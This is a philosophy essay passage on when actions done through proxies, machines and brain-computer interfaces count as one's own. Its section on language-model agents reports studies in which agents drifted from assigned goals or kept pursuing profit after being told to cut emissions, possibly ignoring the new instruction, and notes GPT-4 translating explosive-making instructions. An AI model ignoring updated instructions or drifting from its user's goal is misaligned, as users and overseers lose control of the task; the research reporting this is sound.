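Ludwig's explanation begins with what he calls status functions. A piece of paper can serve as a 20-dollar bill only because people accept it as one. A person can also have a status function, such as being a judge or a spokesperson, which she performs by acting. In his simplest example, the members of a group agree on a message and appoint someone to deliver it. Their audience agrees, at least tacitly, to treat what she says in that role as the group's announcement. When she delivers the message and the audience can recognise that she is speaking in her role, the group has announced something. Her words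 would commit only herself if the group had not authorised her, and they could not serve as the group's announcement unless the audience accepted them as such.

A purely causal account would struggle to explain how a group can make an announcement through a spokesperson. As Gardner observed, announcing and promising do not consist in causing a separate result, so it would not be enough for the group to cause its spokesperson to speak. Ludwig answers that her speaking partly constitutes the group's announcement, as moving the pieces according to the rules partly constitutes a game of chess.

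A proxy may have wide discretion over whether and how to carry out the first agent's intention. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best. When she buys shares in his name, he has bought them. He is intentionally handling his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy those particular shares, and may never have heard of the company. A proxy can also have the power to appoint further proxies, so the first agent may act through someone he or she did not choose.

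The investor bought the shares his proxy chose, although he had no intention to buy those particular shares. Stringer, by contrast, brought about an outcome that matches his intention in every important respect, but it is not something he did. So for results of this kind, a detailed match between intention and outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for attribution. The investor's proxy decides nearly everything, but her discretion does not count against attribution, because he has authorised her to decide on his behalf. The neurophysiologist's discretion over whether the patient's arm would rise did seem to count against it.

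But authorisation has limits. Nobody can eat lunch by proxy, because eating does not depend on what other people accept. Even with institutional acts, what the proxy does is not always something the person represented also does. Ludwig notes that citizens do not vote on legislation when their representatives vote on it, although he regards them as agents of what the representatives do in their name. Building a palace, like eating, does not depend on collective acceptance. The king would have built his palace even if nobody outside the building site knew whom the masons were working for. The masons, like the investor's proxy, act for someone else under his authority. But Ludwig's status functions, which rest on collective acceptance, can explain why the proxy's purchase of shares counts as the investor's and not why the masons' building counts as the king's.

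Authorising a proxy may also not be enough to make the principal fully responsible. Altner and Rachar, introducing a collection of papers on group agency, summarise Grace Paterson's account of when a principal is responsible just as if she had performed the proxy's act herself. Paterson requires both that the proxy be authorised and that there be a certain coherence in how the proxy acts for the principal. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, treats acts such as a landlord's sale through an estate agent as collective, and holds the principal and the proxy each responsible for what they contribute.

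### Responsible for what someone else did

Even if Stringer did not kill Mouzone, he may be fully to blame for the killing. Blomberg argues for this by comparing the original case with one in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80 per cent chance of success. He relies on a principle adapted from Carolina Sartorio. Suppose someone is responsible for an action, and intends and foresees that it will probably cause an outcome. If it causes the outcome in roughly the way she intended and foresaw, she is responsible for the outcome and for bringing it about.

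When Stringer shoots Mouzone, he directly controls only the movement of his finger. Whether Mouzone dies then depends on the gun, the bullet and whether a bird flies into its path. When Stringer talks to Omar, he directly controls only the movements of his mouth, and the rest depends on Omar. In both cases he moves his body to bring about Mouzone's death and succeeds in roughly the way he expected. If he is fully blameworthy for the death in one case, it is hard to see why he should be less blameworthy in the other.

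Blomberg argues that it makes no moral difference whether Stringer is responsible for Omar's action or only for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone. When we blame Stringer for shooting Mouzone, we also blame him mainly for an outcome, since hardly anyone cares which finger he pulled the trigger with. This argument is convincing about blame, and it works without settling whether "killed" is true of Stringer, which confirms that attribution is a separate question.

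Omar is also fully to blame, but this does not reduce Stringer's blame. It would only if each wrong came with a fixed amount of blame to divide among those responsible. Blomberg calls this view the "pie model" and cites Michael Zimmerman's "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985) among the works that criticise it. The two men may still deserve different degrees of blame. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality.

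Someone who thinks that nobody is responsible for anything beyond his control will reject Sartorio's principle, but he cannot easily treat the two cases differently, since Stringer has no more control over a bullet in flight than over Omar. Other philosophers accept responsibility for outcomes but require more when the outcome is someone else's free act. David Atenasio and Saba Bazargan-Forward appeal to authorisation. If Stringer led a gang and ordered a subordinate to kill Mouzone, they would say he is responsible because the order authorises the subordinate to act for him. Blomberg thinks the order matters only because it lets Stringer foresee what the subordinate will do. The original case supports Blomberg, since Stringer seems just as guilty there even though he has authorised nothing. Authorisation is still needed to explain why the investor owns the shares, so it may matter more for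 attribution than for blame.

The requirement that the outcome come about in roughly the expected way raises the problem of deviance again. Suppose Omar is so upset by the news that he drives off to find Mouzone, fails to watch the road, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be Mouzone. Stringer has caused the death he intended, through the man he intended to use. But Omar did not kill Mouzone intentionally, and Blomberg's principle does not make Stringer responsible for the death, although he is still to blame for trying to bring it about.

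A person's responsibility for a death can also differ from their causal role in it without any deviance. If a witness had told Omar the truth without knowing how he would react, she would have caused the killing just as Stringer did, but she would not be to blame for it. Blomberg mentions a bodyguard, Lamar, who falls asleep at his post and so allows someone to kill Mouzone. Lamar did not want Mouzone dead and could truthfully say "I didn't do it", but that would not excuse him.

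## When a machine counts as a second agent

Peacocke's clause excludes causal routes through another person's intentions, and Bishop defines a heteromesial chain as one that runs through the intentional actions of a second agent. Both philosophers had people in mind, but a computer could take the neurophysiologist's place by reading the patient's intention and stimulating her nerves. If the computer only relays her intention, as a wire would, then she raises her arm, but it is doubtful that she does if the computer is a second agent.

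### Two implants

Buckareff describes two devices and reaches opposite verdicts about them. The first is a fail-safe device that a neurosurgeon implants in someone's brain. It carries out the patient's intentions when they agree with those of its designer. Buckareff does not regard the device as an agent, but he thinks the chain is deviant whenever it intervenes, because it implements its designer's intentions "by proxy". The second is a prosthesis that takes over from damaged tissue in Plum's prefrontal cortex. It switches on when Plum is trying to make a decision and enables him to make it. Buckareff holds that Plum really decides, since the prosthesis has no intentions and does a job that living tissue would otherwise do. He calls this chain heteromesial too, but it does not meet Bishop's definition, because no second agent acts in it.

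Having a designer cannot be what distinguishes the fail-safe device from Plum's prosthesis, because someone designed the prosthesis too. One might say that the device acts for its designer, since he made it and gave it its purpose, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes how people's standing intentions can work through a machine in this way. A bank's computer's messages about a customer called Samuel refer to him even though nobody at the bank is thinking of him, partly because of the general intentions of its programmer and staff. But the designer of the fail-safe device finished his work before the patient formed her intention, like the surgeon who repaired my hand last year. Pereboom also imagines a manipulating machine that came into existence spontaneously. If such a machine did exactly what the fail-safe device does, the patient would have just as much control over her arm,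 although the machine would not be anyone's proxy.

Being integrated into the patient does not settle whether a device counts as a second agent either. Suppose the company that makes Plum's prosthesis programs it to block any decision to buy from a competitor. The prosthesis still replaces damaged tissue and does most of what the tissue did, but it now serves the company as well as Plum.

This suggests that selectivity is the problem, since the fail-safe device carries out only some intentions. However, Magill's intervener with a switch is selective too, and his patient seems to act whenever the intervener leaves the switch alone. Like that intervener, the designer of a device that only filters the patient's intentions can prevent a movement but cannot substitute another. Buckareff's verdict therefore seems too strict for such a device. If the device instead forces the designer's favourite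 movement whenever the patient intends something else, her arm rises by the same angle whatever she intends, and the sensitivity condition already excludes the case. We don't have to decide whether the device is an agent in either version.

The remaining difference is that the prosthesis serves Plum's goals and the fail-safe device serves its designer's. But Peacocke's neurophysiologist also serves his patient's goals, and he still seems to prevent her from acting. So a device that serves the patient's goals might prevent her from acting too, if it were enough like the neurophysiologist.

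### Aims, discretion and control loops

Three features of the neurophysiologist could make him a second agent. He has his own aims, which explain why he helps the patient and could lead him to stop. He can decide whether and how to carry out her intention. He may also run his own control loop, like the servo-system in Bishop's version of the case.

| System | Aims of its own | Discretion | Control loop of its own |
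|---|---|---|---|
| Neurophysiologist | Yes | Yes | Only if he monitors the arm |
| Prosthetic nerve | No | No | Only if it adjusts itself |
| Fail-safe implant | No, it serves its designer's | No, it applies a fixed rule | Not necessarily |
| Thermostat | No, it keeps the temperature its user sets | No | Yes |
| Learned controller | Doubtful | Over means, in a weak sense | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Disputed | Over means, and sometimes over whether to comply | Yes |

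A machine can run a control loop without being a second agent. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees on a cold morning warms the room, although the thermostat alone measures the temperature and switches the boiler on and off. Ruben's self-adjusting nerve does the same job inside a patient's body. A second agent also doesn't need to run a control loop, since the neurophysiologist who sends a single impulse and looks away is still a second agent.

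Unlike an ordinary thermostat, a learned controller works out its own rule from data. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, imagine a patient with an implant that monitors her brain and stimulates it to prevent depression. She agrees to a treatment that works on the serotonin system, as her previous medication did. After several months of learning, the implant detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her brain's reward circuits instead. This averts the episode but leaves her euphoric and impulsive. The implant has pursued the goal its makers gave it by a means none of them chose.

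Tesink and colleagues argue that a designer's control over such a device shrinks with every new input, so it is less plausible that the designer is the one interfering with her mind. If they are right, Buckareff could not always trace a learned device's behaviour to its designer's intentions. Tesink and colleagues assume instead that the implant may itself be an agent, and they draw on a functionalist account by Floridi and Sanders. On that account, a system is an agent if it is autonomous, interactive and adaptive, even if it has no mental states. "Autonomous" here means only that no other agent is controlling it.

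This standard is too low for Peacocke's clause, though it may suit their purpose of asking whether a device can infringe someone's rights over her own mind. The cerebellum, a part of the brain that learns from errors in movement, also responds to its surroundings and adapts without anyone controlling it, yet nobody thinks it prevents people from raising their own arms. One could reply that the cerebellum is part of the person, but then it matters where the person ends, and an implant may become part of her too.

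Tesink and colleagues ask whether the user and the implant are two agents, a single agent or some kind of hybrid. In favour of a single agent, they quote Walter Glannon's view that sharing control with a device is not fundamentally different from sharing it with one's own unconscious processes. If so, the device cannot be a second agent. But they also note that if the device's states are not the user's own, those states may cause behaviour through a deviant chain.

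In another of their examples, a device stimulates someone's brain so that she forms an intention to wave, and her arm then moves in the usual way. The device acts before she forms the intention, as Brand's hypnotist does, so it cannot make the chain from her intention to her movement heteromesial, even if it is an agent.

Discretion seems the most important of the three features, since it separates the neurophysiologist from a nerve. His choices depend on what he wants to achieve, so a machine with discretion like his would need aims as well as unpredictability.

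### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to artificial systems. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Under this definition, Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

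To make this precise, Ward and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model. The model contains one decision, some chance variables, and utility variables that measure how good the result is for the agent. A policy is a rule for making the decision. Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ but could have followed $\hat{\pi}$. It intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables in a given situation if those variables belong to a set $Y$, and that situation belongs to the set of situations $W$ chosen for them, such that:

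$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\right]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from $\hat{\pi}$ if, in the situations in $W$, the variables in $Y$ were guaranteed to take the values they would have had under $\pi$. The inequality must also fail for any smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$, which excludes side effects such as the loss of the car.

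One of their examples is a program that recommends videos. Half of its users want comedy and half want drama. Users watch anything that matches their preference and anything addictive. The program gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. If it always shows addictive videos, its expected utility is 1. If it always showed comedy, only the comedy lovers would watch, so its expected utility would be 0.5. Now suppose the drama lovers are guaranteed to watch whatever it shows. Always showing comedy then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the inequality holds, which it would not without the guarantee. The program therefore intentionally causes the drama lovers to watch. Comparing its policy with always showing drama gives the same result for the comedy lovers. But if a user falls asleep with a video playing and the program counts this as watching, the program does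 not intentionally cause that outcome, because it could not have affected it.

The route to the outcome matters only as far as the agent's causal model represents it. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its model. They use this to explain a case like Omar's accident. Louis, nervous and on his way to kill his uncle, runs over a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. In Louis's model the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so he does not intentionally cause the death by running over the pedestrian.

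The definition does not distinguish the neurophysiologist from a nerve, however. If the patient's arm were guaranteed to rise, she would have no reason to try to raise it, whichever of them connects her brain to her arm. So in both cases she intends to cause her arm to rise. If she knows about the neurophysiologist, she also intends his response, as a means to the movement. The model contains only one decision, so it would have to represent his choice as a chance variable, like the weather. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional action, so this is no objection to them. But their definition can help to identify an agent's aims without showing whether a causal chain is deviant.

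It is also hard to discover what causal model, if any, a real system uses. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of the definition, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and kept hinting when the user said "apple", but gave no hint when the user had already said "banana".

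A thermostat also passes this test, because it leaves the boiler off if sunshine is already keeping the room at 20 degrees. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version applies to a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. They also show how it can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

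### The dispute over language models

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions and see their results, so it clearly has a control loop. In an example from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a model stacking blocks reported that it had finished, received feedback that it was still holding one, and put it down. Such agents can also choose between ways of doing a task, and may refuse to do it. Whether they have aims of their own is disputed.

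Interpretationists have the simplest argument that machines can have beliefs, desires and intentions. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define the view, a system has these states if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. The system does not have to be conscious or intelligent. Functionalists look for states inside the system that function as beliefs and desires. The agents in Smallville, a simulated town described in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), store memories and use a language model to write and revise a plan for each day. The plan depends on what the agent has recorded about its situation and its goals, much as a person's plan depends on beliefs and desires.

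Sceptics doubt that language models have the right kind of states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if this is right, a system might lack the intentions needed to mean something and still intend to finish a task, as an animal can hunt without being able to speak. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, allow that language models may think, but argue that their thinking would probably be only associative, not rational. This challenges their status as second agents more directly. If one thought merely calls up another, the system does not weigh reasons for and against helping someone, whereas the neurophysiologist can.

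Recent experiments have looked for plans inside language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some models represented a word such as "accountant" before writing it, and this representation caused them to write "an" instead of "a". The larger models planned more, but even they seldom planned far ahead. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Altering a model's internal activity at the end of one line of verse could change the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it.

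Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tested for something closer to an intention. Following Bratman, they looked for a state that a system forms before acting, can carry out by different means, and keeps until it has finished. They gave a coding model lists of small tasks. They could usually identify the next task from the model's internal activity a few words or symbols before the model began it. When they copied this activity from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually performed the same task in the new language.

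Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that the model does not carry its goal forward as it writes. It seems to work the goal out repeatedly by rereading the instructions and checking what it has already done. When they made the relevant parts of the model read a different list of tasks, it switched to a task from that list about 94 per cent of the time. They conclude that the model has no goal if a goal must be a single state that persists throughout the action, but that it does have one if an agent may retrieve its goal when needed. The second view seems better, because a clerk who checks his instructions before every keystroke still intends to follow them.

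Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs or intentions inside language models are too fragile, and that researchers should ground claims about these states in behaviour. Studies of goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it started with, provide some behavioural evidence. Arike and colleagues (2025) found in *Technical Report* that every agent they tested drifted to some extent in long tasks that put its goal under pressure.

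In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told each agent to maximise a fund's profits in simulated stock trading, then sent it messages urging it to care about emissions instead. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In another experiment, they changed the instruction itself from maximising profits to cutting emissions. Some models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to pursue profit. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these models had missed the new instruction or deliberately ignored it.

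These results make it hard to say that the models have no stable goals, though they also suggest that those goals depend heavily on the text the models are given. The models could still have intentions, since people also pick up bad habits when they take over a colleague's work. But a model that drifts because of an old transcript has not weighed its user's wishes and decided against them. So the user can lose control of the task without the model taking control in the way the neurophysiologist does.

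Accepting interpretationism would also create a problem for Peacocke's clause. Suppose a prosthetic nerve becomes so sophisticated that the best explanation of its behaviour is that it intends to move the patient's arm as she wishes. An interpretationist would then have to say that the route to the movement runs through another agent's intentions. The clause would imply that the patient can no longer raise her arm, which would be strange, since the nerve responds to her exactly as a simpler one would. The clause would be more plausible if it excluded only second agents with discretion, who could come to want something else and act on it.

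The dispute matters less for attribution. If the manager instructs a language-model agent to cancel an order and it does, she has cancelled the order on either view, whether by using a tool, as the sceptics would say, or by giving an instruction, as their opponents would. But if the same model controlled an implant that moved her arm, and was as free as the neurophysiologist to do something else, whether she had raised her arm might depend on whether the model had aims of its own.

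## Brain–computer interfaces and other real cases of mediated movement

In a brain–computer interface, a decoder does work that nerves and muscles would otherwise do. Some decoders only pass on what a person is trying to do, as a prosthetic nerve would, but others also rely on predictions about what she wants. If those predictions have enough influence on the output, it becomes doubtful whether she moved a cursor or said words herself.

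### From brain activity to a sentence

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a system that a man they call T15 used at home for well over a year. He is paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and his speech is very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, the system produces a sentence in six steps:

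1. The electrodes record electrical activity from individual neurons and their surroundings.
2. Software extracts two features from each electrode: how often the voltage crosses a threshold, and how much power the signal has in the band where neurons fire. This gives 512 numbers for every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network, trained on T15's earlier attempts to say known sentences, estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English.
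4. A language model looks for probable sequences of words that fit these estimates, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The words appear on a screen as he goes along.
5. When he stops, the software processes the whole sentence again, and a large language model rescores the candidates. With the newest decoder this typically takes about 1.8 seconds.
6. T15 reads the sentence, corrects it if he wants to, and rates its accuracy. He can then have it read aloud in a synthetic voice modelled on his own before his illness, or send it to his computer as typing.

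When Card and colleagues asked T15 to say sentences shown on a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right. Earlier systems made many more mistakes. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* mentions one with a vocabulary of the same size that decoded 62 words per minute but got 23.8 per cent of them wrong.

In ordinary conversation only T15 knew what he was trying to say, so Card and colleagues relied on his ratings. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3 per cent were right the first time and T15 corrected another 12.9 per cent. He rated 26.1 per cent mostly correct, meaning that about two thirds or more of the words were right. He averaged 56 words per minute, compared with fewer than 7 with his previous methods.

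The test with known sentences is good evidence that the words come from T15. If the language model has no access to the sentence on the screen, it could not guess nearly every word from its knowledge of English alone. If T15 had tried to say something else, the system would have produced something else, so it meets the sensitivity condition over a very wide range of sentences. The system also has no discretion over whether to pass a sentence on.

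Bishop's feedback condition hardly constrains such a system. Card and colleagues describe it as "quasi-open loop", since T15 gets little information that could help him adjust a word while attempting it. The attempt resembles a flick of the finger in this respect. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* describes a different speech system that turns brain activity directly into sound in under 10 milliseconds, so the user can hear the voice and adjust what he is doing. This user has more control over how he speaks than T15 does, but it would be strange to conclude that only he is speaking.

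### Moving a cursor without moving a hand

T15 could also control a cursor. At first, the researchers told him to try to move his right hand as if it held a mouse, and to squeeze his fist to click. A second neural network turned the resulting brain activity into a new cursor velocity every 10 milliseconds. To train it, they had him move the cursor to targets and assumed that he always wanted to go straight to the target and hold still once he reached it. So the network learned about his intentions partly from what the researchers had told him to do.

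T15 said that over time he stopped thinking about his hand and used "intuition" to simply move the cursor. He is a real counterpart of Pears's child. At first he moved the cursor by trying to move his hand, which made moving the cursor a non-basic action. Later, if his description is right, he did nothing else in order to move it, although the electrodes had stayed in the same place.

This also challenges Davidson's claim that we never do more than move our bodies, since T15's hand does not move. One could reply that he tries to move it and that, as Hornsby holds, trying is itself an action, but this fits his early use of the cursor better than his later use. It seems simpler to say that a person can learn to move a cursor as directly as others move a hand. People would still do many things by moving the cursor. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou,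 Gamez and colleagues, 2025), a participant steered a vehicle remotely and set its speed with a decoded cursor. In a later version, tested in a simulated town, a click applied the brakes. The participant steered the vehicle by moving the cursor, just as other drivers steer by turning a wheel.

### Sharing control with a copilot

Electrodes outside the skull pick up weaker signals than implanted ones, so some researchers supplement them with software that guesses the user's goal. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which four people wore a cap that recorded their brain activity. Three had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. A decoder turned their signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, while an AI copilot with a camera inferred their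 goal and helped them reach it.

All four participants finished both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the unimpaired participants hit cursor targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. In the arm task, the paralysed participant had to move four blocks to designated places. He could not do this without the copilot, but with it he took about six and a half minutes and had a success rate of 93 per cent.

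To see what such help does to a user's control, consider a simple rule that averages two commands:

$$\text{command} = (1 - a) \times \text{user's decoded command} + a \times \text{copilot's command}$$

The weight $a$ is 0 if the user has sole control and 1 if the copilot does. Suppose the user is aiming at a target to the right of the cursor, but the copilot has predicted that she wants one directly above it. Each commands a speed of 10 centimetres per second. If $a$ = 0.2, the cursor moves right at 0.8 × 10 = 8 centimetres per second and up at 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it sets off 14 degrees away from the direction she wanted. If $a$ = 0.8, it moves right at 2 and up at 8, so it sets off 76 degrees away, almost straight towards the copilot's target.

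The table gives the cursor's initial velocity in centimetres per second, first in this case and then if either the user or the copilot switches to a target on the opposite side.

| Commands | a = 0.2 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| User right, copilot up | 8 right, 2 up | 2 right, 8 up |
| User left, copilot up | 8 left, 2 up | 2 left, 8 up |
| User right, copilot down | 8 right, 2 down | 2 right, 8 down |

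Neither setting gives the user exactly the movement she intends, so neither strictly meets the sensitivity condition while the copilot is wrong. But when she changes her mind, the cursor's direction swings by 152 degrees at $a$ = 0.2 and by only 28 degrees at $a$ = 0.8. She therefore has most of the control at the lower setting and very little at the higher one, according to the two-way test.

She can also see the cursor, but whether she can correct the copilot's mistake depends on $a$. Suppose she gets the cursor onto her target and wants to hold it there, while the copilot keeps pulling it away at 10 centimetres per second. At $a$ = 0.2, the pull is 2 centimetres per second, and she can cancel it with an opposing command of 2.5. At $a$ = 0.8, the pull is 8, and she would need a command of 40. If the decoder never gives her more than 10, she can't keep the cursor on the target. She gets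 visual feedback in both cases, so Bishop's condition is met in both, but she can use that feedback to hold the cursor in place only at the lower setting.

If the copilot guesses correctly, however, both commands are for 10 centimetres per second to the right, and the cursor goes right at that speed whatever the value of $a$. So we can't tell from a success rate alone how much of the work the user did. This matters for the robotic arm because the copilot had a camera view of the four blocks on the table, which gave it a fair chance of guessing which one the user wanted. A language model can hardly guess a sentence it has not seen.

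Commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), bioengineer Eduardo Fernández wrote that the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". He cautioned that the study had only one patient and did not use everyday tasks. He was optimistic because, once someone's goal is known, the movements needed to reach it are often stereotyped and software can help with them. On this view, the user still controls the goal but gives up some control over how to reach it.

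Whether Fernández is right depends on where the copilot's guess comes from. If it comes mainly from the user's own signals, then when her intention changes, the copilot's command soon changes too, and the arm follows her even when $a$ is high. The copilot then resembles one of Pears's action-aids, which strengthen the process by which someone moves. If the guess comes mainly from the camera, the arm will go to the most likely block whether or not she wants it, so she loses control when the guess about her goal is wrong.

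Even when the user controls the goal, some descriptions of what she did are true and others are false. She can move the block to the corner of the table without closing the gripper, just as the king built his palace without laying its bricks.

A small amount of guidance from a device doesn't seem to stop an action from being the user's own. T15 could select buttons by looking at them, and Card and colleagues added a "magnetization" feature that drew his gaze pointer towards the centre of a nearby button. He still selected the button, because the pointer was drawn to it only when he was already looking close to it.

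Full automation can leave less doubt about what the user did than blending her commands with the machine's. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a particular mental state, such as imagining a movement, triggers a routine that the machine then performs by itself. A user who knows this starts the routine intentionally, as she might start a washing machine, and what follows is an effect of something she has already done. When the commands are blended, there is no point at which her part ends and the machine's begins.

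### The feeling of being in control

Users of the automatic routines often prefer more control, even though the routines can perform better. Their preference is a reason to give them more control, but their sense of agency, the feeling that they are producing a movement, is not a reliable guide to whether they are. Pears's gunman would be wrong about whether he was producing the movement, as Nielsen's participants were about the hand they were watching. Wegner and colleagues (2004) called a feeling of control over another person's movements "vicarious agency".

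Copilots could easily encourage the same mistake. People tend to feel that they have done something when what they see matches what they intended, and a copilot that predicts the user's intention well will produce this match at $a$ = 0.8 as well as at $a$ = 0.2. The user might feel more in control at the higher setting because the cursor would wobble less. To find out how much control she has, we would have to make the copilot predict wrongly and see where the cursor went.

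Someone can also act without the feeling. A beginner who has to imagine squeezing a fist to click still clicks, even though he may feel that the computer is doing something odd in response to him.

### Whose sentence is it?

A language model in a speech decoder has a role similar to the copilot's, since it favours what people usually say. Suppose a user tries to say "I left my goat outside". Her brain activity fits "goat" three times as well as "coat", but the language model considers "coat" 30 times as likely in that sentence. The system combines the two by multiplying the odds:

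$$\frac{P(\text{coat} \mid \text{activity})}{P(\text{goat} \mid \text{activity})} = \frac{30}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} = 10$$

It therefore displays "coat". It would also have displayed "coat" if she had been trying to say that word and her brain activity had fitted it three times as well, since the odds would then have been 90 to 1.

In this sentence, then, the system outputs "coat" whether she attempts "coat" or "goat". Strictly applied, the sensitivity condition would imply that she did not produce the word "coat" even when she attempted it. This is too strict, because she would have got "keys" or "umbrella" if she had attempted those, and dependence comes in degrees here, as it does on Lewis's account of sight. But when she attempts "goat" and gets "coat", the language model has replaced the word she attempted.

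This is hard to notice because the language model makes mistakes look like ordinary English. T15 rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only mostly correct. A reader can tell that this is surprising, but not which words are wrong, or even that any are. In the sentences that T15 corrected, he changed about one word in eight.

T15's chance to make corrections matters more than how the system produced its first guess. When he reads a sentence on the screen and has the synthetic voice say it, he performs a further action, and he knows which words he is choosing. Even if the language model supplied one of them, he has said it, just as someone who signs a letter a secretary drafted has sent it. But when he is tired and lets a wrong word through, he has uttered a word he never meant to say. His system also has a profanity filter, which can presumably keep an intended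 word off the screen. He controls this filter, unlike the switch in Magill's case, so he has little reason to complain that someone else is deciding what he says.

Suppose the language model goes further and finishes a sentence the user has only begun. She starts to say "I will pay you" and it adds "on Friday". If she reads this and accepts it, she has promised to pay on Friday. If the sentence goes out before she sees it, she is more like the investor whose proxy bought shares he had never heard of. If she had authorised the system to settle such details, she would be bound by what it settled. But nobody could authorise it to answer when a doctor asks her whether something hurts. The doctor wants to find out how she feels, and the model's answer would be worthless however probable it was.

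This is a reason to be wary of making speech decoders as fast as possible. A system that produces sound within 10 milliseconds restores something like natural conversation, but the user cannot approve a word before other people hear it. She can only take it back, as people do when they misspeak. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if the sounds come almost entirely from her own brain activity, but it is less attractive if a language model has filled some of them in.

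How the user can object also matters. Paradromics (2026), a brain implant company, announced that the first participant in its trial had chosen her own words and held a phone conversation with her grandchildren. The company says that the system decoded her first free sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say", exactly as she intended. In free speech, only she can confirm this. She still has some speech, which her husband can often understand, so she could contradict the machine if it misrepresented her. T15 could use his eyes to rate and correct his decoder's output. But if the decoder were a person's only means of communication, her objections would have to pass through it, and its language model might turn a "no" into a "yes" if it assigned a higher probability to agreement.

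### People who pass on what others mean

Before he had the implant, T15 often spoke through people who had learned to understand him and repeated his words, at about 7 words per minute. Unlike his decoder, an interpreter is plainly a second agent, who could soften a remark or leave it out. Still, when the interpreter repeats T15's request to turn on the air conditioning, T15 has asked for it. He has already acted by making sounds that somebody can understand, so this is a case of attribution. The interpreter is his spokesperson, and T15 can hear whether she repeats him accurately.

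Facilitated communication is harder to assess because the helper takes part in the movement. A facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. If the facilitator only steadies the hand, she is like Bishop's assistant and the user is typing. If she guides it to the letters, she is the author, even if she believes she is only steadying it. Neither of them can settle which is happening by reporting how it feels, and the movement looks the same to an onlooker in both cases.

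Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested whether the user or the facilitator was writing by showing them different pictures. Suppose the user sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, and neither knows what the other has seen. If the typed word is "key", it reflects what the user knows, but if it is "cup", it reflects what the facilitator knows, and the user did not write it. The test works because it makes the two people's knowledge differ, whereas in everyday use they usually know the same things.

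A machine can be tested in the same way. When T15 copies a sentence from a screen, he has seen the sentence and the language model has not. To test a copilot, an experimenter could tell the user to pick up the red block while giving the copilot misleading evidence that she wants the blue one. The experimenter could also give a language model a false account of the conversation and see whether the user's answers began to fit it. Such a test would be especially useful for people who cannot correct the output independently.

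A brain-to-brain link connects two people. Rao and colleagues described one in 2014, and in some later work one person's neural signals move another person's hand. Suppose that Ana imagines moving her hand, and a computer detects this and stimulates Ben so that his finger presses a key. The causal chain passes through a second person, but it is not heteromesial, because Ben does nothing intentionally between Ana's intention and the key press. His finger is part of the mechanism, so Ana pressed the key with Ben's finger, much as Pears might say that she could press it with a prosthetic one. This is consistent with Brand's principle that no one can perform someone else's action, because Ben did not perform an action.

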